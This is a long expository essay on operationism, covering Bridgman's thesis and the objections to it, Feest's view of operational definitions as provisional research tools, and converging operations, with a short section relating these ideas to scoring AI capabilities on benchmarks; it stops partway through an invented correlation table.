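# Operational definitions as provisional tools: the modern defence of operationism and its use for AI capabilities

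## What operationism claimed and why philosophers rejected it

Operationism (often spelled "operationalism") is the doctrine that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations by which scientists measure it. On this view, "length" names certain things people do with rulers, and "temperature" names certain things they do with thermometers. The American physicist Percy Williams Bridgman published the best-known statement of the doctrine in 1927. Psychologists took it up in the 1930s, but by the middle of the century most philosophers had turned against it. Psychology students still learn to give an "operational definition" of whatever they study. In this century, the philosophers Hasok Chang, Uljana Feest and Elina Vessonen have defended narrower versions of the idea, in which an operational definition can start or serve an inquiry without permanently settling what a concept means.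 The dispute now also matters for AI, because researchers describe what an AI system can do largely by how it scores on tests.

### Bridgman's thesis and where it came from

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a sentence critics have quoted ever since. He held that a concept is synonymous with its operations, so specifying the operations fully defines the concept.

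Bridgman's main example was length. To find the length of a house lot, you lay a rod against it, mark where the far end falls, slide the rod along in a straight line until its near end meets the mark, and repeat. The length is the number of times you laid down the rod. This is impractical across a wide valley, so a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it, and calculates the remaining distances from the angles. Unlike measuring with a rod, this calculation relies on the assumptions that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for light beams. Bridgman called rod length "tactual" and the surveyor's length "optical", and held that strictly they should have different names.

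We can't measure the distance to the moon with rods, but we can time a light signal there and back, an example Chang uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* labels length measured with a ruler "length-1" and length measured by timing a light signal "length-2". Bridgman let physicists use the single word "length" for both as long as the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both would work, but he considered this a convenience.

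Bridgman also used the thesis to rule out some concepts. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly whatever else happens. Every procedure for telling the time compares one process with another, so no operation corresponds to Newton's phrase, and Bridgman concluded that "absolute time" is meaningless. He said this rather than that absolute time does not exist, and added that it tells us nothing new about nature and only makes explicit what the operations of measuring time already imply. The same goes for familiar concepts when they are applied where nobody can yet perform the operations that define them. Talk about the diameter of an electron, for example, worried him a good deal.

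Bridgman's own laboratory work was one of two experiences that pushed him this way. He won a Nobel Prize for studying matter under very high pressure. Chang tells how Bridgman reached pressures nearly a hundred times greater than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge failed, leaving him no ready way to know the pressure. Kemble and Birch's memoir, *Percy Williams Bridgman* (1970), shows that he was working on how to measure pressure before he reached record pressures. His first papers, from 1908 and 1909, went no higher than about 6,500 kilograms per square centimetre, not much beyond what others were reaching, and his main concern in them was to establish an adequate way of measuring pressure.

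Bridgman did this by using one gauge to check another. A free-piston gauge balances the fluid against known weights on a piston, which makes it a fairly direct measure, but it did not fit into a leak-free apparatus, so for routine work he wanted a gauge he could seal inside. He tried the electrical resistance of mercury, then switched to a coil of wire made of manganin, an alloy whose resistance another experimenter had found to vary linearly with pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres. No one knew whether it stayed linear above that until 1911, when Bridgman built a free-piston gauge that worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre and checked the wire against it up to 12,000. Kemble and Birch surmise that he originally meant something close to this daily round of pumping, adjusting and reading by "operational". This is only conjecture, but it fits his hands-on way of working, which included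 drilling his own steel pipes.

The other experience was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which Bridgman had to teach at short notice in 1914 and found distressing. An observer can see whether two events in the same place happen together, but for events far apart, someone has to specify a test. Einstein proposed sending light from each event to the point midway between them and calling the events simultaneous if the two beams arrive together. Observers in relative motion who apply this procedure get different answers about the same pair of events. Simultaneity therefore depends on the observer's motion as well as on the events, whereas physicists had always supposed that it depended on the events alone.

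Most physicists admired Einstein's discovery about simultaneity, but Bridgman was more struck that anyone had needed to make it. Physicists had a settled use of "simultaneous" for nearby events, and had applied the word to distant events without noticing that nothing settled its use there. If they had asked what one does to find out whether distant events are simultaneous, they would have seen the gap before any experiment made them look for it. Bridgman wanted physicists to ask the same question about all their concepts, so that they could do without "the services of the unborn Einsteins".

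### Intelligence and the tests

Physicists mostly accepted only the parts of this that they already believed. The enthusiasm came from psychology. The psychologist Christopher Green recounts that behaviourists wanted a science of observable conduct and were looking for a respectable philosophy to support it (Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*). The most famous operationist slogan, "Intelligence is what the tests test," is older than Bridgman's book. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote it in a magazine article of 1923 (Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*).

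The slogan is milder in context than when quoted alone, when it sounds like a refusal to think about what intelligence is. Boring called it a narrow definition, said he would have preferred a more technical word, and proposed to keep it only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". That qualification is close to what the modern defenders want, but people who quote the slogan usually omit it.

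### The objections

L. J. Russell objected in 1928, within a year of Bridgman's book. According to Green, Russell argued that if a ruler and a triangulation give the same width for a field, everyone takes this as a sign that both methods work. But if the two methods define two concepts, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in a person's mouth and a ruler across the chest both reading 37. Disagreement wouldn't matter either, since two different quantities have no reason to match. There is also no natural limit to the number of concepts. Two rulers are two instruments, and two people using one ruler perform two operations, as does one person who measures on Monday and again on Tuesday, so each act of measurement could end up defining its own concept.

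Bridgman had a partial answer. He remarked that a full description of measuring with a rod would include the rod's path and speed, and that physicists omit these details because experience has shown that they make no difference to the result. On this view, two acts belong to one operation if the differences between them don't affect the result. This is sensible and matches laboratory practice, but it is hard to reconcile with his thesis. To find that two procedures give the same result, you have to treat their readings as measurements of the same thing, and the strict doctrine doesn't allow for anything beyond the procedures that both could be measuring. Green notices a similar inconsistency in Bridgman's talk of better and worse operations. An electronic watch keeps better time than a spring-driven one only if time exists apart from either watch.

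The philosopher Donald Gillies made a shorter argument in 1972 that may be the most damaging of all. A test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Gillies pointed out that if the test defines the concept, it is valid by convention and nobody needs to check (Chang's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates the point). But scientists do check whether their measures are valid, and they find that some are not.

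Bridgman, for example, calibrated his own gauges against a fixed point, the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. All the compressibility measurements he made with the manganin gauge depended on that figure. According to Kemble and Birch, experimenters with much more elaborate apparatus later got 7,715.6, which suggests that Bridgman was wrong by about 1 percent. But if his procedure was what "pressure" meant, he could not have been wrong, and the later experimenters had measured something else with the same name. An operationist might reply that they performed the same operation with more care. But "more care" appeals to a standard of getting the pressure right, and that standard lies outside the procedure. Realists about measurement, who hold that quantities have values whether or not anybody measures them, argue more generally that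 without such values it is hard to explain what scientists mean by error, or why new methods so often improve on old ones.

Carl Hempel was associated with logical positivism, which tied the meaning of a statement to the ways of verifying it, and he thought operationism was closely akin to that view. But in 1966 he objected to what operationism would do to the structure of science. He pictured scientific knowledge as a net in which the knots are concepts and the threads are laws, and he thought a central aim of science was to keep that net simple and unified as it grows. Operationism would split length into ruler length, triangulated length and light-signal length, and every law that mentions length would split with it. The swing of a pendulum would depend on its ruler length by one law and on its light-signal length by another. Hempel wrote that the stock of concepts would become "practically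 unmanageable, but theoretically endless".

Bridgman would not have been much troubled by this, because he doubted that nature was unified. He told physicists to give up the demand that all of nature fit into any formula. He thought experiment had to show whether two methods measure the same thing, and the history of simultaneity is at least one case where presuming unity went badly. So on the charge of multiplying concepts, the two men disagree about who has the burden of proof. Hempel also made an objection that does not depend on nature being simple. As laws accumulate, scientists often revise the procedures by which they first applied a concept, because they find in light of those laws that the procedures were inaccurate. If the concept is identical to the procedures, scientists cannot correct them and can only replace the concept with a new one.

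Green also reports Hempel's other argument, from 1952. By the mid-1930s, Rudolf Carnap and other positivists had realised that no set of operations can completely define a term that applies to a potentially infinite number of cases. Hempel thought this incompleteness was good for science. He argued that terms need "openness of meaning", because if what we already know fixed their meaning entirely, there would be nothing left to discover.

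Stated that way, the argument is too strong, because a closed definition still leaves plenty of facts to find. Boring closed his article by listing what one can say about intelligence after agreeing to define it as what the tests test. It is a common factor in many abilities, develops mostly in childhood, and is largely settled by the age of five. But a closed definition does rule out some important findings. If intelligence is whatever the tests test, nobody can discover that they have left out part of it or lumped two abilities together under one name. Boring allowed for such discoveries with the word "until", whereas Bridgman ruled them out with the word "synonymous".

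It was also unclear what counted as an operation. Bridgman had allowed mental operations from the start, to accommodate mathematics, and later allowed "paper-and-pencil" operations too. The physicist Henry Margenau objected that the doctrine excludes nothing if reasoning and calculating count as operations, and excludes a great deal of good physics if only laboratory procedures count. Bridgman had also criticised Einstein for abandoning the operational attitude in the general theory of relativity. Einstein replied in 1949 that a physical theory does not need a separate test for every one of its assertions.

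Bridgman himself stopped defending the 1927 thesis as it stood. In 1938 he admitted that the sentence about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a 1953 symposium on his ideas, he said he felt he had only a historical connection with operationism, that he had "created a Frankenstein", and that he abhorred the word because it suggested a dogma. He still thought it more fruitful to analyse science into things people do than into objects and entities. People who defend operational definitions today don't have to defend the original thesis either.

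### Three things an operational definition can be

People use "operational definition" in at least three senses, and much of the later argument depends on which one they mean. Green's example illustrates all three. A psychologist wants to study anger and decides to record blood pressure.

She might hold that anger is just the rise in blood pressure. The operation is then the whole meaning of the concept, as in Bridgman's thesis, and every objection above applies to her. By her definition, a man whose blood pressure rises from fear is angry.

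The psychologist might instead hold that a rise in blood pressure is a fallible indicator of anger, which is a state of the person that can be present without it. The frightened man's raised blood pressure is then a false positive. Green thinks most psychologists believe something like this, whatever their textbooks call it, and points out that it has little to do with what operationists proposed in the 1920s. This use avoids the objections because it doesn't equate the measurement with what is measured. But the psychologist now needs some reason to think that blood pressure and anger go together, which Bridgman's thesis would not have required.

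Or she might adopt a rule for a purpose, such as counting a person as angry in this study if the reading rises by a set amount. Philosophers in the tradition known as conventionalism worked out the logic of such rules for physics. Ernst Mach observed in the 1890s that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and that no fact decides which of them expands evenly until somebody chooses a standard. Hans Reichenbach likewise regarded the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when you carry it about as a rule for using the word "length", neither true nor false. He also thought that such rules supplement a concept's ordinary theoretical definition rather than replace it. According to the measurement entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why conventionalism avoids many of operationism's problems. Although such a rule can't be false, it can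 suit its purpose badly. If the psychologist wants to know whom to send on an anger-management course, a rule that also counts frightened people as angry is a poor one, however precisely she states it.

These three uses are easy to confuse because they can be worded identically. "We define anger as a rise in blood pressure" could express any of them, and a writer can shift from one to another without changing the sentence.

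### The question about AI

An evaluation gives an AI system tasks and scores what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks that many researchers share so that they can compare systems. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, such as particular tools, time limits and instructions, rather than what it did on one test. Suppose a system solves 75 of the 100 programming problems in a benchmark. That score may overstate its capability to write working programs if it saw the solutions during training, or understate it if the instructions were poorly written.

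A researcher can close that gap by defining programming ability, in an AI system, as what the programming benchmark tests. This definition has the same form as Boring's slogan about intelligence. If she means it as Bridgman meant his thesis in 1927, the benchmark cannot mismeasure programming ability, and Gillies's objection applies in full. But she may say, as Boring did, that the definition is only a place to start. The question is whether the modern defence of operational definitions gives her good reason to define the capability this way, and what she would have to do after seeing the scores to keep the definition provisional in practice.

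## Feest: operational definitions as tools for studying something not yet understood

Boring meant his definition of intelligence to last only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He didn't explain how research that starts from such a definition could produce observations that change it. Uljana Feest, a philosopher at Leibniz University Hannover who first trained in psychology, has worked on that problem for two decades.

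In her historical study *Operationism in psychology*, Feest (2005) argued that psychologists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a concept. The specification was partial because they thought the concept covered more than the test, and temporary because they expected to learn more. On her reading, they were not proposing a theory of what gives scientific words their meaning, so the standard objections to such a theory mostly do not apply to them.

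Five years later, she turned to method in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2010), asking how scientists form a concept of something they know little about and how that concept then helps them investigate it. She proposed thinking of concepts as research tools. *Exploratory Experiments, Concept Formation, and Theory Construction in Psychology* (2012) continued this work, and her book *Operationism in Psychology* (2025) combines the history and the method.

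Feest's view resembles that of the psychologist who treats a rise in blood pressure as a fallible indicator of anger. But that psychologist already knows a good deal about anger, having felt it herself, and can tell it from fear without measuring blood pressure. Feest is interested in cases where nobody can yet say much about what the indicator indicates. She calls the thing under investigation an "object of research" and describes such cases as having "conceptual openness", meaning that the concept of the object is unsettled and findings can change it.

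### Implicit memory, step by step

Feest's main example is implicit memory, though she also discusses short-term memory. In ordinary memory tests, participants try to remember what they saw earlier. In a recall test they list the words they saw, and in a recognition test they pick them out from among words they didn't see. In a priming test, nobody asks them to remember anything. The experimenter might ask them to identify a blurred word or name some kinds of fruit, and then compare how they do on items they saw earlier with how they do on items they didn't. If a participant identifies 60 of 100 blurred words that appeared on an earlier list, and only 40 of 100 similar words that didn't, the priming effect is the difference of 20 words.

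The puzzle is that people can do very badly on ordinary memory tests and still show normal priming. *Specificity of priming*, a review of neuroscience research on the effect, describes patients with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes, on the inner side of the brain. They usually have severe trouble with recall and recognition, but their priming is normal even when their recognition of the same items is at chance. If the test is to say which of two words was on the list, chance means getting half of them right. So a patient may have no idea which words she saw, although having seen them helps her identify them as much as it helps a healthy person.

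Psychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that something affects performance on one kind of test but not on the other. The result could arise because priming tests are more sensitive, since amnesic patients may keep a trace of the list that a priming test can detect but a recognition test cannot. Other dissociations are harder to explain this way. Roediger (1990), in *Implicit Memory*, reviewed evidence that people remember pictures better than words on recall and recognition tests, while words produce more priming than pictures on several priming tests. If both kinds of test measured the strength of a single memory and differed only in sensitivity, pictures should not do better than words on one kind and worse on the other.

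Results like these led researchers to posit a distinct kind of memory. They did not yet have much of a concept of it, as Feest emphasised in an interview with the editor of *The Psychologist*, Jon Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. But they could pick it out by defining implicit memory as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. From the mid-1980s, psychologists used a slightly more general definition, on which implicit memory is revealed when earlier experience improves performance on a task that doesn't require conscious or intentional recollection. They meant this to describe the person's experience at the time of retrieval, without committing themselves to a separate memory system in the brain.

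Even a definition this thin lets a researcher design an experiment. Suppose she wants to know whether implicit memory fades as quickly as ordinary memory. She first needs to know which results would count as signs of implicit memory. Under the operational definition, these are priming scores, so she can test some people a day after they saw the list and others a week after. In *Exploring Implicit Memory*, a project summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Feest calls this step from a question to an experimental design the "operationalization" of the question. It requires an operational definition but is distinct from it, since one definition can be used for many questions.

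The researcher's conclusions depend on the assumptions that priming scores indicate implicit memory and that nothing else has distorted the scores. If priming is as strong after a week as after a day, she has reason to believe that implicit memory lasts at least a week, but only to the extent that she has reason to trust both assumptions. Feest thinks scientists are usually in this position with a new object of research. They have no theory from which to derive their beliefs about it, but an experiment can still support those beliefs, given their assumptions.

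Researchers soon have to check the assumption about distortion, because a person taking a priming test may notice that some of the answers come from the earlier list and start thinking back to it. Her score would then partly reflect ordinary recall. One way to check is to give two groups the same word beginnings, such as "gua–". The first group completes them with words from the list, and the second writes whatever word comes to mind first. If thinking about the meaning of the words when they first saw them helps only the first group, the second group probably isn't trying to remember. Schacter, Bowers and Booker proposed the "retrieval intentionality criterion", which distinguishes implicit from explicit memory by whether the person intends to retrieve anything.

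This work on the test also affected the concept. Schacter and colleagues distinguished the intention to retrieve something from the awareness of having remembered it. Someone can complete "gua–" with "guava" without trying to remember anything, and then realise that she saw the word ten minutes ago. It isn't obvious whether that is implicit memory, and the early definition, which referred to "conscious or intentional" recollection, didn't settle the matter. Once researchers had separated intention from awareness, they could ask about each. Psychologists also came to treat the learning of perceptual, motor and cognitive skills as an expression of implicit memory, because people can improve at a task without recalling the practice sessions. Since skill learning is not priming, they could no longer define implicit memory as whatever priming tests reveal.

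Feest thinks that psychologists who began to use new tests were learning more about the same object of research, whereas a strict operationist would say they had begun to study a different one. She told Sutton that an object such as implicit memory consists of several phenomena: patterns of response on priming tests, a lack of awareness, and whatever goes on in storage and retrieval. The operational definition gives researchers access to one of these, and they learn about the others as their research proceeds.

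It is harder to say what makes it the same object throughout. Priming and skill learning both happen without recollection, but so do many other things, so this is a weak reason for grouping them. Psychologists may have found more of what they were looking for, or they may have put two different abilities under one name. The sequence of tests and definitions can't settle this by itself.

### Did Stevens and Tolman work this way?

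Implicit memory is a recent case, and the psychologists who studied it could learn from half a century of criticism of operationism. Feest's historical claim is about earlier psychologists, in particular Stanley Smith Stevens, Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, who had much less of that criticism to learn from. She told Sutton that even in the early days, most psychologists did not hold the naive view that a kind of memory is "nothing but" what a test measures.

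Stevens is a difficult case for Feest. He studied sensation at Harvard. Nobody can inspect another person's experience, but others can observe whether that person responds differently to two tones, so Stevens proposed to define experience through such discriminative reactions. According to Green, he made discrimination the basic operation in a hierarchy. If two observers can't agree on whether a man is angry, they may agree on whether he is violent, or at least on whether his movements are swift and sudden. At the lowest level, they must agree on whether he moved at all, or science has no common basis. Stevens added that observers usually agree well before reaching that level.

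This fits Feest's reading quite well. A researcher who wants to know about sensations can use discriminations as public evidence of them, without holding that a sensation is nothing more than a discrimination. But Stevens also made sweeping statements about meaning, which Verhaegh quotes in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, a history drawn largely from the Harvard archives. In 1935 Stevens wrote that a concept "has empirical meaning only if it stands for definite, concrete operations". A concept could pass this test and still mean more than its operations. In 1946 he ruled that out by writing that a psychological concept means "nothing more" than what psychologists do to observe the thing it names. He also hoped for a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions", which is hard to reconcile with regarding his definitions as temporary.

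Other early operationists used definitions to end inquiries. One target was Fechner's law, which relates the strength of a stimulus to the sensation it causes:

γ = k × log(β/b)

Here β is the size of the stimulus, b is the threshold at which a person just notices it, and k is a constant. Psychologists usually read γ as the intensity of the sensation. In 1930 the psychologist H. M. Johnson objected that γ means only the operations experimenters use to determine the other three quantities. He argued that anyone who wants to equate γ with felt intensity must first specify an independent way of measuring felt intensity. Johnson took this requirement as a reason to drop the subject, remarking that busy people don't usually entertain such questions for long. The requirement is a reasonable request for evidence, but a researcher of the kind Feest describes would respond to it by looking for the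 second measure.

B. F. Skinner, then a graduate student at Harvard, also did not treat operational definitions as provisional. He defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response, and in 1932 he wrote himself a plan for the next three decades that included "operational definitions of all psychological concepts". Verhaegh concludes that Stevens's colleagues mostly used operationism to justify the views of psychology they already held and to attack rival schools. A psychologist who uses a definition this way has little interest in learning that it needs changing.

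So Feest's claim is more convincing about what some of these psychologists did in their laboratories than about what they said they were doing. She can reply that scientists often describe their methods badly, and that Bridgman's followers were more doctrinaire than he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it highly doubtful that he intended a universal theory of meaning, and his 1927 book, which contains his famous sentence, also warns that physical concepts are too "hazy" for any clean-cut logical analysis. The publisher's selection of praise for Feest's book includes an endorsement by Gary Hatfield, a philosopher of psychology, who writes that her analysis shows operationism in psychology was a tool for guiding research. It also quotes a reviewer in the journal *Metascience*, who credits her with dispelling "caricatures of operationism as a failed positivist relic".

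Tolman is a better case for her. In 1936 he proposed an operational definition of a rat's "food-demand", which is roughly its hunger. The experimenter withholds food for a set number of hours, then counts how many times the rat crosses an electrified grid to get food within a fixed period. Repeating this for different numbers of hours gives a curve that relates hours without food to crossings. Tolman wrote that anyone who knows how long a rat has gone without food can then use the curve to look up its demand, even in conditions where the demand "may no longer betray itself simply and directly" in behaviour. He seems to have meant more by the demand than the crossings, since he thought it could be present without showing directly in behaviour.

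Green and Feest agree that Tolman believed in the states he defined, although in the 1930s he insisted that words like "purpose" and "cognition" were convenient labels for patterns of behaviour. In 1959 he admitted that his inner variables had come mainly from his own experience. Green considers Tolman's approach a confusion that "turned operationism inside-out", because Bridgman offered operations as replacements for concepts he distrusted, whereas Tolman used them to make such concepts respectable.

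Green supports this with Tolman's own data. The number of crossings rose until the rats had gone 48 hours without food, stayed at about the same level until 96 hours, and then fell. If crossings expressed only hunger, a rat would get no hungrier between 48 and 96 hours and would then get less hungry. Green calls this nonsense. He says the rat has reached the limit of its running ability by 48 hours and is weak from hunger by 96. He also points out that the crossings never measured hunger alone, because they depend on how well a rat tolerates shock.

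Green is right about the data, but they don't count against using the crossings as Feest recommends. Only someone who had defined hunger as the number of crossings would have to accept the absurd conclusion. Because Tolman's curve conflicts with what everyone already believed about hunger, it shows that crossings are a poor guide to hunger after two days. A researcher who treats crossings as provisional evidence could then repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger shocks to see how much tolerance of shock affects the curve, or offer the starving rats food that they don't have to run for.

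A reviewer of Green's paper similarly suggested that Tolman's inversion might have rescued operationism. Green conceded that it had, in a superficial sense. If crossings are a symptom of hunger, a second test need not define a second kind of hunger, and one test can be better than another. But he thought this returned psychology to what it did before Bridgman, which was to measure indirectly something nobody can observe. In his view these are no longer operational definitions, and Tolman had no answer to Bridgman's question of what the unobservable thing is supposed to be.

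Green has a point about the name. Hull wrote in 1943 that what he called an intervening variable "is never directly observed but is an inference" from other observations, and he presented this as the lesson of Bridgman's book, which it plainly isn't. But Hull's sentence is also good evidence for Feest, because it shows that a leading operationist explicitly rejected the doctrine that philosophers later refuted. Green compares Tolman and Hull with Bridgman and finds that they misunderstood him, while Feest asks what a psychologist needs in order to study hunger or memory at all and finds that their approach was sensible. She still has to explain how researchers can use indirect measurements to learn about what they can't observe directly, and her answer is a theory of exploration.

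### What exploration involves

Feest told Sutton that much of the philosophy of science relies on the fiction that scientists have already finished building their theories. A scientist tests a theory by deriving a prediction from it and checking the result, using a fixed vocabulary throughout. For example, a psychologist testing a theory of how implicit memory decays must already know what counts as implicit memory. Feest thinks psychologists are often at an earlier stage, still trying to describe the phenomenon and find out what belongs to it.

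Feest sets this out in most detail with Berna Devezer in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why It Matters)* (2026). They describe exploratory research as a long, repeated process in which scientists try to establish regularities connected with an object of research, find its boundaries, and describe it theoretically. Its two essential features, in their account, are that the researcher systematically varies the conditions and does so in a situation of conceptual openness.

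The emphasis on variation comes from the historian of science Friedrich Steinle, who contrasted exploratory experiments with theory-driven ones in 1997. A scientist doing a theory-driven experiment has specific expectations about the possible outcomes, whereas one doing an exploratory experiment varies the conditions to see what matters and to find regularities. Later writers pointed out that many exploratory experiments rely heavily on theory, and Feest and Devezer agree. They compare the researcher to someone looking for food in unfamiliar country. She couldn't search without a concept of food and some idea of how edible things look and smell. But she may come across something she would never have thought to call food, which will widen her concept.

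On this account, a researcher can test hypotheses while exploring. For example, an experiment might test the hypothesis that words produce more priming than pictures. The experiment is part of an exploration if the researcher is also prepared to change her idea of implicit memory, or of what a priming test measures, because of the result. So a researcher who repeats one priming test on more and more people isn't exploring much, however precise her average becomes. Feest has said, provocatively, that replication is overrated. An experiment may replicate perfectly even though an uncontrolled factor produces the result every time, and a failure to replicate may be a clue about the object being studied.

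Feest and Devezer also argue against a narrower use of the word "exploratory". After many published findings in psychology failed to replicate, reformers wanted to stop researchers from presenting patterns they had found in their data as hypotheses they had set out to test. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed in 2012 that researchers should call an analysis confirmatory only if they specified it before seeing the data, and label everything else exploratory.

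Feest and Devezer think this sets the standard for exploration far too low. It allows researchers to run invalid statistics and report only the patterns they like, as long as they call the work exploratory. They remark that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment. Their better argument is that an experiment's results depend on the hypothesis it was designed to test, so analysing the data in more ways can explore only what the experiment covered. If every participant saw printed words, for example, no later analysis of the scores can show how they would have done with pictures.

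Labelling an analysis "exploratory" doesn't oblige a researcher to question her test when the results go against it. Feest and Devezer also ask her to state the assumptions built into her concepts and instruments, so that she and others can examine them. They support openness about which analyses a researcher planned, and object only that planning an analysis in advance doesn't show that the test was worth running.

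They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl as a precursor. He wrote in 1978 that psychological concepts are "open", meaning that researchers can always add to a concept's list of indicators, and each indicator is only probably linked to what it indicates. Meehl expected concepts to drift as psychologists improved their tests, and wanted concepts and tests to change together. This is close to what happened with implicit memory, where trying to keep deliberate recall out of priming tests led psychologists to separate intention from awareness.

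Feest and Devezer also extend exploration to mathematical models and computer simulations. Writing down a vague idea as a model forces a researcher to state what she had left vague, and varying the model's parameters shows which of her assumptions affect the results. As Feest and Devezer acknowledge, she can't learn from the model whether those assumptions are true of people. For that she still needs an experiment, so she has to decide what to count as evidence of the object.

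### How a researcher could find out that the object does not exist

In her summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Feest writes that an operational definition only tentatively treats certain data as indicating a phenomenon. The data may turn out not to indicate it, or the phenomenon may not exist. A researcher who uses priming tests to define implicit memory in this way can therefore be wrong about whether it exists. If implicit memory were by definition whatever the tests measure, it would exist as long as they gave a result.

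Researchers find this out by discovering experimental artifacts. Feest defines an artifact historically, as data that scientists once took to support a belief but now recognise had a different cause from the one they supposed. If everyone who showed priming had been deliberately thinking back to the list, the priming scores would be real and repeatable, but they would result from ordinary recall, and psychologists would lose their reason for positing another kind of memory. Priming in amnesic patients makes this explanation unlikely, since people who can't recognise the words can hardly be recalling them on purpose.

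But finding an artifact doesn't show that the object doesn't exist. When Tolman's rats stopped running, people concluded that the grid had stopped measuring hunger, not that hunger didn't exist, because they had plenty of other evidence of hunger. With a newly posited object, there may be no other evidence. If psychologists had explained away every priming result, they could still have claimed that implicit memory exists and that they hadn't yet found a good test for it. That claim would have been hard to refute, but they would have had no reason left to believe it.

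The effects could also be real without implicit memory being a distinct kind of memory. Words produce more priming than pictures, but many priming tests ask people to identify or complete printed words. Someone who has just read a word has practised this, while someone who has seen a picture has not. Perhaps earlier experience helps most when it resembles the later task, in which case we may not need two kinds of memory to explain the difference between the tests. A researcher can investigate this by asking people to identify blurred pictures instead. If pictures now produce more priming than words, part of the original dissociation came from the choice of test.

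Feest's broader views make it difficult to say what it would mean for implicit memory not to exist. She denies that psychological kinds have essences independent of human minds. In *Progress in Psychology* she takes the objects of psychological research to be capacities of whole people and animals, which researchers often pick out using everyday terms. People clearly have a capacity to benefit from experiences they don't recollect. So in one sense, demonstrating priming is almost enough to show that implicit memory exists, and the open question is whether this capacity is unified enough to deserve a single concept. A researcher can get evidence on that, but the answer is likely to be a matter of degree and will depend partly on what the researcher wants the concept for.

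There is also no clear point at which a researcher should give up on the object she is studying. Feest and Devezer say that exploration continues until researchers have fully described the object and have raised and examined most of the questions about it. A researcher can use this criterion to recognise success, but not to decide how many failed tests should persuade her to abandon the object rather than look for a better test. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in another endorsement of Feest's book, compares it with Hasok Chang's history of temperature and observes that Chang had the luxury of knowing how past disputes had turned out. Feest is describing ongoing research, so she can show that psychologists revised their concept of implicit memory, but she can't yet point to a settled concept that vindicates the revisions.

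Vessonen, by contrast, thinks that for some concepts a test can properly serve as the definition, so there is no hidden object to be wrong about. On Feest's view there might always be such an object, and a researcher who has only priming tests would struggle to discover that she is wrong about it, because every result she gets already assumes that priming indicates implicit memory. To question that assumption she needs evidence that doesn't depend on it, which usually means a different kind of test.

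## Several measures of one thing: what converging operations converge on

A second kind of test helps only if it wouldn't go wrong for the same reason as the first. In *Operationism and the Concept of Perception*, the American psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen (1956) built on this idea by recommending "converging operations", two or more procedures that together let an experimenter choose between rival explanations of a result. A new procedure helps her choose between two explanations only if they predict different outcomes for it, because then the result will count against one of them. A procedure that uses entirely different equipment still can't help if both explanations predict the same outcome.

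### Removing one explanation at a time

Psychologists were then arguing about "perceptual defence", a supposed tendency to block upsetting things from awareness. Experimenters typically flashed a word on a screen too briefly for anyone to read, then lengthened the exposure until the participant named it. Elliott McGinnies reported in 1949 that students needed longer exposures for taboo words than for neutral ones such as "apple", and he took this as evidence of perceptual defence. But the students may have read the taboo words just as quickly but hesitated to say them to a professor. They always had to say the word on the screen, so trouble seeing it and reluctance to say it would produce the same result.

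An experimenter can separate these explanations by swapping the answers. Participants say "apple" when they see the taboo word, and say the taboo word when they see "apple". If they have trouble seeing the taboo word, they will still need longer exposures when it is on the screen, but if they are reluctant to say it, they will need longer exposures when "apple" is on the screen. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, judged later experiments by whether they ruled out this kind of response bias.

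If the taboo word on the screen still takes longer, there is another possible explanation, which Davis Howes and Richard Solomon raised in 1950. Taboo words are rare in print, and people recognise rare words more slowly. Swapping the answers can't exclude this, because the rare word is still the one on the screen. The experimenter needs another procedure, such as comparing taboo words with neutral words that are equally rare. If the taboo words still take longer, perceptual defence is more credible than it was at the start, because the experiments have excluded two alternative explanations.

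McGinnies had also measured how much the students' skin sweated, and found a stronger reaction to taboo words even on exposures too short for the students to name the word. But a student who suspected that she had seen a taboo word, and was waiting to be sure before she said it, would sweat as well. Reluctance to speak therefore remained a possible explanation, even though the two measures used different instruments and gave results that fitted together.

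The method is particularly useful when participants cannot answer questions. An infant who looks longer at a new picture than at a familiar one has noticed some difference, but may have noticed only a change in brightness. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommended converging operations for studying what infants experience, to narrow down the possible explanations of their behaviour.

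### Traits and methods

Garner and colleagues were thinking of experiments, in which a researcher can change one condition at a time. Psychologists who study differences between people usually can't do that and have to rely on correlations between tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to look for convergence in those correlations, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They noted that every score reflects both the trait a test is supposed to measure and the method it uses. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick the high numbers on any questionnaire.

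Suppose the psychologist studying anger wants to know how easily different people become angry. She gives each participant a questionnaire and asks an acquaintance to rate the same person. Campbell and Fiske would have her measure at least one other trait by the same two methods. Fearfulness is a good choice, since she already knows that fear can be mistaken for anger when blood pressure is the measure. She now has four measures and calculates the correlation for each of the six possible pairs. A correlation is near 1 when people who score high on one measure also score high on the other, and near 0 when the two sets of scores are almost unrelated.

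The correlations below are invented. They show two ways her results might turn out.

| Pair of measures | What the pair shares | Result A (invented) | Result B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger questionnaire and anger rating | Trait | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Fear questionnaire and fear rating | Trait | 0.58 | 0.12 |
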